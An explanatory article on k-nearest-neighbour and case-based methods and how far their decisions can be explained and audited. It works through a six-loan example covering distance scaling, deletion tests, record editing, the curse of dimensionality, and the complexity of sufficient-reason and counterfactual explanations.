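# Checking single AI decisions by their cases: instance-based methods and whole-model transparency

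## Background: deciding from stored cases, and two things "explaining a model" can mean

Instance-based methods are machine-learning methods that store past examples and decide a new one by comparing it with them. A bank that screened loan applications this way would keep its old applications, record whether each borrower repaid, and judge a new applicant by whether the most similar past borrowers repaid. Each stored example is called a case and consists of its features (income, debts, years in the job) and its known outcome, or label. The cases make up the case base, and the new application is the query.

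Most machine learning instead uses the examples to fit one general rule during training, and the finished system needs only that rule. For linear regression, the rule consists of one weight per feature, and for a neural network, it consists of a large number of weights. The bank could then delete its old files without changing any of the system's answers. Computer scientists call this eager learning because the generalising happens before a query arrives. Instance-based methods are a form of lazy learning, in which nearly all the computation happens after a query arrives.

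A lazy learner needs almost no training, and a new case takes effect as soon as someone adds it to the file, which suits a shop whose stock and customers change every day. Most of the computation happens when someone asks a question. In the simplest version, the computer compares the query with every stored case, so a case base ten times as large takes about ten times as long to search. All the cases also have to stay in storage.

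The best-known instance-based method is k-nearest neighbours, or k-NN. It needs a case base, a whole number k, and a distance measure, which is a formula for how alike two cases are, including the scale and weight of each feature. Given a query, the program finds the k nearest cases and returns their majority label, or their average value if the outcome is a number such as a price. If k is 5 and four of the five nearest borrowers repaid, the program predicts that the applicant will repay. It computes each answer afresh from the cases near the query and never fits a general rule for applicants. This is called local inference.

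### Where the idea came from

*Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, took up the old statistical problem of deciding whether an observation z came from population F or population G. A statistician who knows the populations' probability densities, f and g, can do no better than to choose F when the ratio f(z)/g(z) exceeds a threshold c, set according to how much each kind of mistake matters. In practice, nobody knows f and g. Statisticians usually assumed a shape for them, typically the bell curve, estimated its parameters from samples, and treated the estimates as correct. Fix and Hodges warned that this could give very bad results when the assumed shape was wrong.

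They proposed to estimate the densities directly, and only at the point z. Take m sample points from F and n from G. Draw a region around z just large enough to hold k points from the two samples together, and count how many of these came from F (call the number M) and how many from G (call it N). If the region has volume v, then M/(mv) estimates f(z) and N/(nv) estimates g(z). The volume cancels when one is divided by the other:

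f(z)/g(z) ≈ (M/m) / (N/n)

With samples of equal size and a threshold of 1, this is a majority vote among the k neighbours. Fix and Hodges also proved that, as the samples grow, the probability that the method's decision matches that of the ideal procedure approaches 1, provided that k also grows but makes up an ever smaller share of the samples. The proof assumes that the densities are continuous at z and not both zero there.

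In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out a limit on the error from classifying a case by its single nearest neighbour. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that the nearest-neighbour rule has at most twice the error probability of the best possible rule, so that in a sense half the classification information in an infinite sample lies in the nearest neighbour. If the best possible rule errs on 4 per cent of queries, copying the label of the closest case errs on no more than 8 per cent. This limit assumes an infinite sample, so it does not apply to a bank's case base of eight hundred files.

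Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, made a more general argument for working locally. In 1995 he advised against solving a harder, more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. A bank with three applicants waiting needs only three answers, not a rule for every conceivable applicant. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston turned this advice into an algorithm that estimates values at a given set of points without first estimating the general function, and they reported that it can be more accurate than the usual two-step approach. *Local Algorithms for Pattern Recognition and Dependencies Estimation*, by Vapnik and Bottou, supplied a theoretical framework for local learning algorithms. These arguments address only accuracy. Skipping the general rule also has a drawback for anyone who has to oversee the system, because they would read that rule to find out how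 the system behaves.

Researchers in artificial intelligence had meanwhile arrived at stored cases from psychology, and in particular from Roger Schank's theory of how one situation reminds people of another. The field that grew out of this is case-based reasoning. Its first system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the work of all such systems as a cycle of four steps:

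1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

In one of their examples, a physician's patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, and he uses the old diagnosis and treatment to work out the new ones. They add that the resemblance should come from important symptoms and not from, say, hair colour. In k-NN, the distance measure has to base similarity on the important features.

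k-NN carries out the retrieval and a bare form of reuse, in which the program copies or averages the old outcomes. Aamodt and Plaza accordingly treat instance-based methods as a "highly syntactic" branch of the family, where cases are simple lists of feature values and a large number of them makes up for the lack of background knowledge. What they regard as typical case-based systems hold richer records and can adapt an old solution to new circumstances. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis along with the patient's observed features. A case in k-NN has features and a label, with no record of why the one went with the other.

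### One answer or the whole model

"Explaining a model" can mean explaining one of its outputs or explaining its behavior as a whole. A rejected applicant who wants to know why the bank turned her down needs a local explanation, which says why the model gave one particular output. The bank's auditor wants to know how the system treats the self-employed, or whether a higher income ever counts against anyone. That requires whole-model transparency, a person's ability to understand how a model behaves across all inputs. Researchers also call this global interpretability, which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes as understanding how a trained model makes its predictions and which of its parts influence them most.

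An explanation of one decision is easy to mistake for an explanation of the whole model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of the saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image where a change would most affect a neural network's answer. Each map applies only to its own image, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, so studying a few of them is not enough to understand the network.

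Lipton's paper also introduced three senses of "transparency" that are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, sorts models by them.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. He also points out that a large model may need little work to produce one answer, as in a decision tree with a huge number of branches where each decision follows one short path. In k-NN, a person can recount five neighbours' votes in a minute, but the model is the whole case base, and nobody can hold ten thousand records in mind at once.

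*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. k-NN is largely decomposable if its features are readable, because each case records something that happened. The weights in the distance measure may be harder to interpret.

Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* for properties of the learning algorithm, such as whether training provably converges to a unique solution. Plain k-NN involves almost no training, so such questions hardly arise. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term more loosely, for the procedure that produces the output, and gives k-NN as its example of a transparent method.

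Lipton did not assess k-NN himself. The survey *Explainable AI* (2021) lists it among the models that meet all three conditions, though that seems doubtful when the case base is large. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the conditions as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under this scheme, a method can stop being simulatable as its case base grows but remain decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Size affects other models too. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

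### Faithful, sound and complete explanations

A faithful explanation reports what the model's computation used. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* treats faithfulness to the model's behaviour as a basic aim of explanation, alongside raising users' understanding and trust. These aims can conflict, because an explanation can satisfy the person who hears it and still be false. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions while another learned to put the strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. The resulting text could sound sensible but might not describe the actual decisions. People can give misleading explanations too. Lipton cites work by journalists and social scientists on admissions decisions that officials attributed to virtues such as "leadership", an explanation that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

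Similar cases can be faithful or unfaithful in the same way. When a k-NN program prints the five neighbours whose votes it counted, the list is part of the computation. After a neural network has classified a tumour as malignant, one can also search its training examples for tumours that the network represents in a similar way and show those to the doctor. Lipton calls this explanation by example and classes it as an explanation after the fact. Both displays are example-based explanations and might look identical on a screen, but the network didn't look up any of the displayed tumours to reach its answer.

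Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) divides it into soundness and completeness, terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system ("the whole truth").

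Their experiment shows the difference, using a music recommender with a k-NN stage. The program took five artists that a participant wanted to hear, found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm, and used those listeners' tastes to pick more artists. A set of 100 decision trees then selected the songs. To lower completeness, the researchers showed participants only five of the 15 neighbours and left out the overview of how the program worked. To lower soundness, they explained the choice of songs with a single one-feature tree instead of the 100 trees that had made it. By the same standard, a bank that showed an applicant two of her five neighbours would be giving a sound but incomplete explanation.

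"The whole truth" can mean the whole truth about one decision or about the model. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) defines completeness in the wider sense, as how well an explanation generalises, and suggests measuring it by the share of all instances the explanation applies to. Five neighbours and a distance measure may fully explain why one applicant was refused but apply to hardly anyone else.

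*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, repeats three principles from Kulesza's work: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. It notes that the third conflicts with the other two. The conflict is unusually stark for k-NN, because a perfectly sound and complete description of the model exists from the start: the case base, the distance measure and the value of k. A bank could always disclose all of this, but no one could take it in unless the case base were very small. This raises the question of why k-NN is so hard to understand as a whole when its single answers are so easy to explain.

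## How a decision is computed from cases, and how a person checks it

A person with a calculator can repeat every step of a single k-NN decision: scaling the features, measuring the distances, finding the k nearest cases and counting their votes.

Suppose a bank has six old loans on file and uses k = 3. An applicant, Q, earns 40,000 a year and has missed two payments on earlier debts.

| Case | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Outcome | Distance from Q |
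|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 2 | repaid | 0.20 |
| B | 36 | 1 | repaid | 1.08 |
| C | 45 | 3 | defaulted | 1.12 |
| D | 39 | 4 | defaulted | 2.00 |
| E | 38 | 4 | defaulted | 2.01 |
| F | 61 | 2 | repaid | 2.10 |

The program first divides the incomes by 10, so that a gap of 10,000 counts as much as one missed payment (a different scale could change which cases are nearest). It then treats the two features as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance from Q to each case. B earns 4,000 less than Q and missed one fewer payment, so the differences are 0.4 and 1, and the distance is √(0.4² + 1²) = 1.08. The program uses only the three nearest cases, A, B and C. Two of them repaid and one defaulted, so the bank grants the loan.

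Another distance measure, the basic one in the tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020), adds up the differences. The distance from Q is then 0.2 to A, 1.4 to B, 1.5 to C and at least 2.1 to the rest, so the same three cases vote. For features without numbers, such as the type of employment, the difference can count as 0 when two cases match and 1 when they don't.

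### The general form

Write 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted". The prediction for a query is then a sum over all n stored cases, with each label y multiplied by a weight w:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Plain k-NN gives each of the k nearest cases a weight of 1/k and every other case a weight of 0 (*Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?*, 2025). For Q, the sum is ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 ≈ 0.67. D, E and F have zero weight, so they don't affect it. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) turn such an average into a decision using a threshold of 0.5, which for two classes amounts to a majority vote.

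A common variant gives each neighbour a vote of 1 divided by its distance, so A gets 5.00, B gets 0.93 and C gets 0.89. Dividing each vote by the total gives weights that sum to 1, as in the wider family of weighted averages that *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) calls kernel smoothers. The prediction for Q rises from 0.67 with equal weights to 0.87, and most of it now comes from A.

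The bank also has to choose k, and the choice changes the decision for Q. With k = 1, the program copies A's label and the bank lends. With k = 5, C, D and E outvote A and B. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, a larger k averages out more of the luck in individual outcomes but brings in cases that are less like the query. The notes also show that, for numerical predictions, the expected squared error approaches 1 + 1/k times the lowest achievable as the case base grows without limit. With three neighbours, that is a third above the minimum.

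With a real file, the bank has to find a good k by trial, testing each value on cases it has held back from the file. If it tested on cases still in the file, each would be its own nearest neighbour, and k = 1 would look perfect.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who doubts the decision on Q has three records to check, and should check their labels first, because the program assumes they are correct. If A actually defaulted and a clerk entered a repayment, the vote should have gone 2 to 1 against the loan. An error in C's record would matter less, since a third repayment would only make the vote 3 to 0 in favor. A reviewer with half an hour should therefore start with A and B. Even an accurate label can mislead, since "repaid" might cover a borrower whose parents settled the debt after eight months of reminders.

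Judging whether the cases are comparable is harder, and it takes knowledge that isn't in the file. The program compared only two numbers, but the reviewer may notice that B borrowed a tenth of what Q is asking for, or that A took out the loan before the town's main employer closed. The distances help a little, since A is very close to Q, while B and C are more than five times as far away. It is better to decide which cases are comparable before working out how removing one would change the vote, because when the vote is 2 to 1, a reviewer who prefers one outcome will easily find something wrong with a case that counts against it.

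The reviewer can also check how close the vote was. Three neighbours can't split more closely than 2 to 1, and a bank might reasonably send all such decisions to a loan officer. But how close the vote looks depends on the voting rule. The same three cases give 0.67 under equal votes and 0.87 under votes weighted by distance. Much of the 0.87 comes from A, so the margin is less comfortable than it looks. The reviewer therefore needs to know which rule the program used.

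### The deletion test

The reviewer can also measure how much the decision depended on one case by deleting it and running the query again, which needs no retraining. If the deleted case is one of the three neighbours, D moves up from fourth place to join the other two.

- Without A, the voters are B, C and D, and the bank refuses the loan by 2 to 1.
- Without B, the voters are A, C and D, and the bank again refuses by 2 to 1.
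- Without C, the voters are A, B and D, and the bank still grants the loan by 2 to 1.

To run the deletion test by hand, a reviewer has to see D, the fourth case, even though it had no vote in the original decision. A screen that shows only the three neighbours is enough for recounting the vote. The test's result also depends on the voting rule. If votes are weighted by 1 divided by distance, then after B is deleted, A's vote has a weight of 5.00 against a combined 1.39 for C and D, and the bank still lends.

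A case can matter even if deleting it doesn't change the decision. If A, B and C had all repaid, no single deletion could reverse the decision, because the two remaining cases would outvote any replacement. The decision would still rest entirely on those three, and a reviewer would have to delete two of them to overturn it. So when deleting a case changes nothing, it means the decision didn't depend on that case alone.

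Within those limits the answer is exact, because the reviewer runs the same program on the same file with one record removed and sees what the bank would have decided without that record.

### Why a fitted model offers no such list

Suppose the bank instead fits a linear regression to the same six loans. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, a survey that uses mortgage default as its running example, give the general formula: a constant plus a weight for each feature. For the six loans, the least-squares fit is

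score = 1.12 + 0.010 × income − 0.394 × missed payments

with income in thousands. Q scores 0.73, which is above 0.5, so the bank lends. This rule has an obvious attraction for an auditor, who can see at once that each missed payment costs every applicant 0.394. However, there are no borrowers in it, so a reviewer who suspects a bad record has nothing to pull.

This score can also be rewritten as a sum of weights times labels. The weights for Q are 0.26 for A, 0.43 for B, 0.11 for C, 0.07 for D, 0.08 for E and 0.04 for F. None is zero, so even F, who earns 50% more than Q, slightly affects Q's score. A is almost identical to Q, but B has a larger weight because B has the fewest missed payments in the file and so strongly affects the slope of the line. A person can still read the full list for six loans, but sixty thousand loans would produce sixty thousand weights, most of them tiny.

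The deletion test also takes more work, because the bank must refit the line after each deletion. Deleting each of the six loans in turn gives Q scores between 0.64 and 0.90, so no single loan is decisive. For a large neural network, each deletion would require retraining.

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions until they reach an end point, or leaf. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) notes that the tree's prediction is usually the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf as the query. Like k-NN, the tree then bases its prediction on a short list of cases, all weighted equally. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) goes further and treats trees, and many methods that combine them, as nearest-neighbour methods that learn their distances from the training data.

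*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) points out that the weights in a tree depend on the training labels, because the algorithm used those labels to choose its questions. So the deletion test, in which a reviewer removes one case from the leaf and averages the rest, doesn't show what the bank would have decided without that case. To find out, the bank would have to regrow the tree, and Q might then land in a leaf with different cases.

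A random forest, which averages many trees, also has a longer list of cases with nonzero weight. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) shows that a training case has zero weight only if it doesn't share a leaf with the query in any tree. Each additional tree gives a case another chance to share one.

### Repairing decisions by editing the file

A reviewer who finds a bad record can correct it, and the change takes effect with the next query. Suppose C never defaulted and the bank had entered another customer's default in C's file. Changing C's label to "repaid" makes Q's vote 3 to 0 but does not change the decision.

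The wrong label on C matters more to another applicant, R, who earns 43,000 and has missed three payments. R's nearest cases are C at 0.20, A at 1.00 and D at 1.08. The wrong label makes the bank refuse R by 2 to 1, when the correct one would make it lend by 2 to 1. If the bank had kept a log of the cases behind each decision, it could look up every past applicant who had C as a neighbour and reopen those files.

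Deleting C would not have helped R, because E would have moved into third place and the vote among A, D and E would have been 2 to 1 against the loan. Unlike correcting a record, deleting it also discards whatever was true in it.

Either edit affects only queries that have the case among their k nearest neighbours. A new case affects only queries that are closer to it than to their current kth neighbour. Correcting a feature, such as an income with a missing digit, moves the case, so it can change decisions around both the old and new positions.

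This containment holds only while the distance measure stays fixed. Cunningham and Delany assume that the program has rescaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1. Incomes in the loan file run from 36,000 to 61,000. If the bank deletes F, they run from 36,000 to 45,000, and the same gap in income counts for nearly three times as much in every comparison the program makes. F's income therefore affects the distances computed for Q and R, even though F is not a neighbour of either.

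Before deleting a case, a bank can check which other cases rely on it. Cunningham and Delany explain two concepts that Barry Smyth and Mark Keane, researchers in case-based reasoning, introduced for this purpose. A case's coverage set contains the stored cases that it can correctly classify, and its reachability set contains the stored cases that can correctly classify it.

Suppose that C's default was genuine after all, but a reviewer wants to delete C as untypical. With C in the file, the bank can hold out each of the six cases in turn, predict its outcome from its three nearest neighbours among the other five, and get all six right. Without C, it gets D and E wrong, because a borrower who repaid replaces C, a fellow defaulter, among each one's three neighbours. Deleting C doesn't change the decision on Q, but it makes the bank worse at judging people with several missed payments.

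Automatic editing can do much more damage. Wilson's editing rule removes every case whose label disagrees with the majority of its k nearest neighbours, on the assumption that such cases are errors. It removes none of the original six loans. But suppose the bank corrects C's label to "repaid" and then runs the rule, testing each case against the full file. The rule removes C because D and E outvote A. It also removes D and E, because A and the corrected C now outvote the only other case with their label. The three remaining loans were all repaid, so the bank then approves every applicant.

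The result is extreme because there are only six loans, but the weakness is known. Cunningham and Delany warn that noise reduction can remove exceptional or borderline cases that are hard to tell from real errors. Pruning to save time instead removes redundant cases in the middle of a group and tends to keep the odd ones at the border. This may barely reduce accuracy, as Cunningham and Delany found on some datasets, but a reviewer will then see fewer typical cases and more peculiar ones among the neighbours.

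### The advocates' case

The strongest claims for this approach come from people with a commercial interest in it. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model should be interpretable from the outset and that every decision should be traceable directly to the training data that caused it. "With kNN, the model is the data," they write. An auditor can identify the cases relevant to a decision, and editing or removing those cases would have directly affected it. All six worked for Diveplane, whose systems use the method, and the paper's first page includes an invitation to get in touch about the technology. Diveplane later renamed itself Howso and released its engine as open source, as an alternative to "black box" libraries, according to SiliconANGLE's *Howso launches fully auditable and explainable open-source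 AI engine* (2023).

The paper proposes several checks beyond reading the neighbours, and most are easy to try on the loan file. A reviewer can check whether any of the query's features falls outside the range of its neighbours. None of Q's does, since its neighbours A, B and C have incomes from 36,000 to 45,000 and one to three missed payments. The reviewer can also measure the distance from the query to the next case after its k nearest, because a large gap means that the query lies in a thinly populated part of the file. For Q, the next case is D, at a distance of 2.00. Another check uses the "archetype", the case with the same outcome as the decision that lies furthest from cases with a different outcome. For Q, the archetype is B, whose nearest defaulter is 2.19 away.

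The paper adds a score called conviction, which is the surprise expected from a case divided by the surprise it actually causes. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a very low value means the case doesn't fit the pattern of the data, which might be a reason to send the decision to a person.

These tools are sensible, but the causal claim is somewhat overstated. Removing a neighbour always removes its vote, but it may not change the decision, just as removing C did not change Q's.

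Researchers without a stake in the company make a milder version of its case. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) counts instance-based models as one of three major families of interpretable models, alongside those built on feature importance and on rules. Cunningham and Delany list transparency and ease of debugging among the advantages of k-NN. They also say that the neighbours explain a decision well if looking at them is useful as an explanation, a condition the company's sales pitch omits.

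A bank might also give up some accuracy by using this method. Hazard and colleagues tested their version on 78 classification datasets, where its average accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for plain k-NN and 0.79 for a random forest. It fell further behind the forest on 97 datasets with numerical outcomes. There its R² (roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for) was 0.66, compared with 0.53 for plain k-NN and 0.77 for the forest. The paper describes these results as preliminary and says a rigorous review is outside its scope.

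In a later paper, *Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning*, Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues (2023) report closer results. Their method averaged 82.2 per cent accuracy over 146 classification datasets, against 82.0 per cent for gradient boosting, which builds trees to correct one another's errors, and 79.3 per cent for plain k-NN. On numerical outcomes its R² was 0.857, against 0.864 for gradient boosting. The small gaps between the two methods suggest near parity, but six of the seven authors worked for Howso, so an independent replication would be welcome. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the data must fit in a machine's memory and that an emphasis on interpretability may reduce accuracy somewhat. All of these figures measure how well the programs predict, not how often a reviewer with the cases in hand catches a wrong decision.

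The more accurate method also loses some of the simplicity that made the loan example easy to check. Banerjee and colleagues promise influence weights for each case "with perfect attribution", but their distance measure is far more elaborate than a scaled straight-line distance. It weights each feature by how well the program can predict that feature from the others, and the program can average those prediction errors over the entire case base. The neighbours' labels still produce the answer, but every record in the file may have affected which cases became neighbours, and a reviewer can't see this from the short list.

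## What the retrieved cases do not say about the decision

A list of neighbours shows a reviewer which cases voted and how each one turned out, but not why the program chose those cases over others or which of the applicant's features the decision depended on. The program decided Q's application from A, B and C, but a loan officer who knows only that could not tell Q whether income or missed payments mattered more.

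### How the choice of scale changes the neighbours

Suppose a programmer at the bank forgets to divide incomes by 10 and leaves them in thousands.

| Case | Outcome | Distance from Q, income divided by 10 | Distance from Q, income in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| B | repaid | 1.08 | 4.12 |
| C | defaulted | 1.12 | 5.10 |
| D | defaulted | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| E | defaulted | 2.01 | 2.83 |
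| F | repaid | 2.10 | 21.00 |

The three nearest cases are now A, D and E, and the bank refuses the loan by 2 to 1, although the applicant, the file and the value of k have not changed. A reviewer who looked up the new neighbours would find correct labels and incomes within 2,000 of Q's. She might notice that D and E missed twice as many payments as Q, but she could not learn from their records that another scale would have made B and C the neighbours instead.

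The bank lends to this applicant if the scale makes one missed payment equal to more than 2,000 of income, and refuses if it makes it equal to less. Two common ways of setting the scale automatically both favour Q. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 makes one missed payment equal to about 8,300 of income, and dividing every feature by its standard deviation makes it equal to about 7,500. But both figures depend on how widely the values in the file are spread, not on how well income or missed payments predict repayment.

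A program could at least print how much each feature added to each distance. Q's squared distance from B is 1.16, of which 0.16 comes from income and 1 from missed payments. Q's distance from A, the nearest case, comes entirely from income, because A and Q missed the same number of payments. But no change in Q's income would make Q lose the loan, as a later calculation shows, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from these figures that income matters a good deal to Q's result.

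The program can also learn the weights from the labels. *Interpretable Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2021) gives every stored case its own set of feature weights. During training, when a case and a neighbour have similar values for a feature, the program raises that feature's weight if their labels match and lowers it if they don't. Two cases can then differ greatly on a feature with a tiny weight and still count as close. For each decision, the weights attached to the k neighbours show which features counted most in the comparison.

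With five neighbours, this method was more accurate than plain k-NN on 13 of the 14 datasets that Göpfert and colleagues tried, though many of the gains were only one or two percentage points. The largest gain was on radio-antenna readings of the ionosphere, where accuracy rose from 77 to 90 per cent. A reviewer can learn something about features from the weights, but the distances become harder to interpret. Each case now has its own distance measure, so 1.1 from B is not equivalent to 1.1 from C.

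### When all the cases are about equally far away

Q is about ten times as far from F as from A, so it is easy to see why A got a vote and F didn't. With many features, that contrast tends to shrink. A distance adds up the differences on every feature, and when the features are unrelated, a case that is close to the query on some will be far from it on others. As features are added, these differences average out and the total distances become more alike.

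Suppose each case has m independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two random cases is then m/6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2√m. With four features, the standard deviation is 59 per cent of the average. This percentage drops to 12 with 100 features and to about 1 with 10,000.

In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) call a query unstable, for a chosen small number ε, if most cases are less than (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one. They proved that if the spread of the distances, relative to their average size, shrinks to zero as features are added, then for any ε the probability that even the farthest case lies within that limit approaches 1. The distances can converge even when every feature is correlated with every other, as in one of their examples. In their simulations,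 the nearest and farthest cases could become hard to tell apart by distance with as few as 10 to 15 features, which is fewer than many loan forms have.

They also described situations where the nearest neighbour keeps its meaning. Adding features changes nothing if they all copy the same underlying quantity. The nearest neighbour is also meaningful when a query almost exactly matches a stored case or falls inside a tight cluster, although in a cluster the single nearest member may mean little. Real data often has some of this structure. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that contrast falls more slowly when features depend on one another. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that k-NN still classifies reasonably well in high dimensions, though its predictions would be random if distances had fully converged. It attributes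 this to the fact that many datasets with many features vary in only a few independent ways.

Even when the contrast vanishes, the nearest case may still be the right one. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) simulated noisy data in which the relative gap between the closest and the most distant pairs shrank towards zero. In some of those settings, the nearest neighbour of a noisy observation was still very likely to be the correct one, because this depended on the size of the gap relative to the noise. So a bank with 200 features can't assume that its neighbours are either meaningful or arbitrary. Beyer and colleagues recommend taking a sample of typical queries and checking that the nearest cases are clearly separated from the rest. Collecting more cases helps little when there are many features, because the contrast then rises only very slowly with the size of the file, according to *On the Difficulty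 of Nearest Neighbor Search*.

Even well-chosen neighbours can be too detailed to read. If each loan record has 300 fields, a reviewer comparing an applicant with three neighbours has 1,200 values to read and no indication of which ones to look at. But people can compare two photographs at a glance, even though each consists of thousands of numbers.

### Explaining the decision by features

In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) say it is overly simplistic to call k-NN self-interpretable on the grounds that it can identify the cases behind a decision. They contrast this "data perspective" with a "feature perspective", which concerns how the query's own values affect the result, and study two kinds of feature-based explanation.

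A sufficient reason is a set of the query's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. Incomes are again divided by 10. If Q's missed payments stay at 2 and its income varies, A is always among the three nearest cases. B is also among them when the income is below 46,500, and F is when the income is higher. A, B and F all repaid, so the bank lends at every income. "Two missed payments" is therefore a sufficient reason for granting the loan. Q's income of 40,000 is not one, because with three missed payments Q's two nearest cases would be C and D, and the bank would refuse.

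Whether a feature is enough "whatever the other features are" depends on which values the other features can take. Barceló and colleagues allow any number, positive or negative. On that definition, two missed payments would not be enough, because the program would turn down an applicant with an income below about minus 26,000. The bank can reasonably ignore such applicants, but it should say so in its explanation.

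All of a query's features together form a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so the aim is to find a small set. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if no feature can be dropped from it, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Barceló and colleagues show the difference with three yes/no features, which can be read as a bank's fraud check on foreign address, new account and large transfer. Suppose the file contains all eight combinations, and the bank flagged large transfers that involved a foreign address, a new account or both, and no others. A customer with none of the three features passes. "No large transfer" is enough to guarantee that, and so is "no foreign address and no new account", though neither half of the second reason is enough alone. Both reasons are therefore minimal, but only "no large transfer" is minimum.

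A simple way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and drop them one at a time, keeping any whose removal could let the decision change. In the fraud check, the result depends on the order. Trying to drop the transfer first gives the two-part reason, while trying to drop the address first gives the shorter one. Two customers given these different reasons would both have a true explanation, but they might think the bank had treated them differently.

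A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the query, preferably a close one, that would have received a different decision. Q, for example, would have been refused with one more missed payment. Counterfactuals are more useful to people whom the bank refused, such as R, who earns 43,000 and has missed three payments. R would have received the loan with two missed payments instead of three, or with an income just above 50,000, at which F would have replaced D as the third neighbour. The income change is smaller on the bank's scale, at slightly more than 0.7 compared with 1, and is the only one R can act on. Both counterfactuals describe only how the program would respond to a different application, not whether a higher income would make R more likely to repay.

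Every sufficient reason for a decision has to include at least one feature that a given counterfactual changes. Otherwise the counterfactual would reverse the decision while leaving the whole reason intact, and the reason would not be sufficient. A reviewer can use this as a quick test when a supplier provides both kinds of explanation.

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals also depend on the distance measure. If the programmer leaves incomes in thousands, the bank refuses Q, and an income of 50,000 would get Q the loan with no change in missed payments. Under the original scale, income couldn't affect Q's result. Each explanation is faithful to the program that produced it, so neither helps a reviewer judge which scale is sensible.

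### How hard such explanations are to compute

A person can work this out on paper with two features, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets of features that might be the smallest sufficient reason. Researchers had already studied how much computation such explanations require for decision trees and neural networks, and Barceló and colleagues did the same for k-NN, where the amount depends on the distance measure and on k. In the table, *l1 distance* adds up the differences, and *Hamming distance* counts how many yes/no features differ. "Tractable" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

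| Task | Euclidean (straight-line) distance, any fixed k | l1 or Hamming distance, k = 1 | l1 or Hamming distance, k = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a closest counterfactual | tractable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | tractable | tractable | hard |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

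Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two cases form a straight line or, with more features, a flat surface. The region where the bank lends is therefore made up of flat-sided pieces, and standard optimisation methods can quickly find the nearest point of such a piece. For Q, the nearest point where the decision changes lies on the line halfway between B and D, at an income of about 40,470 and 2.47 missed payments. The bank would still have to search for the best answer with a whole number of missed payments.

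The number of pieces also grows very quickly with k, because the method goes through the possible sets of neighbours. The results therefore hold only for a fixed k. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues showed that this growth is probably unavoidable.

Under l1 distance, the boundary between two cases can bend, and finding a closest counterfactual is NP-complete even if k is 1 and the file has only two cases, one with each label. A reviewer could read both cases in a few seconds, but the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of features that one might change. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* shows that, at least for independent and evenly spread features, l1 distance separates near cases from far ones better than Euclidean distance does. A bank that uses many features would therefore gain contrast by choosing l1, but it would lose the guarantee of finding counterfactuals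 quickly.

Checking a sufficient reason under l1 distance is easy when k is 1. For each stored case with the opposite label, the program copies that case's values into the query's free features and checks whether the decision changes. If it never does, the reason is sufficient. In the loan file, this would mean testing only the incomes of C, D and E. The shortcut fails when k is 3, because at least two opposing cases then have to be close to the query at the same time, and copying the values of one may move the query further from the other.

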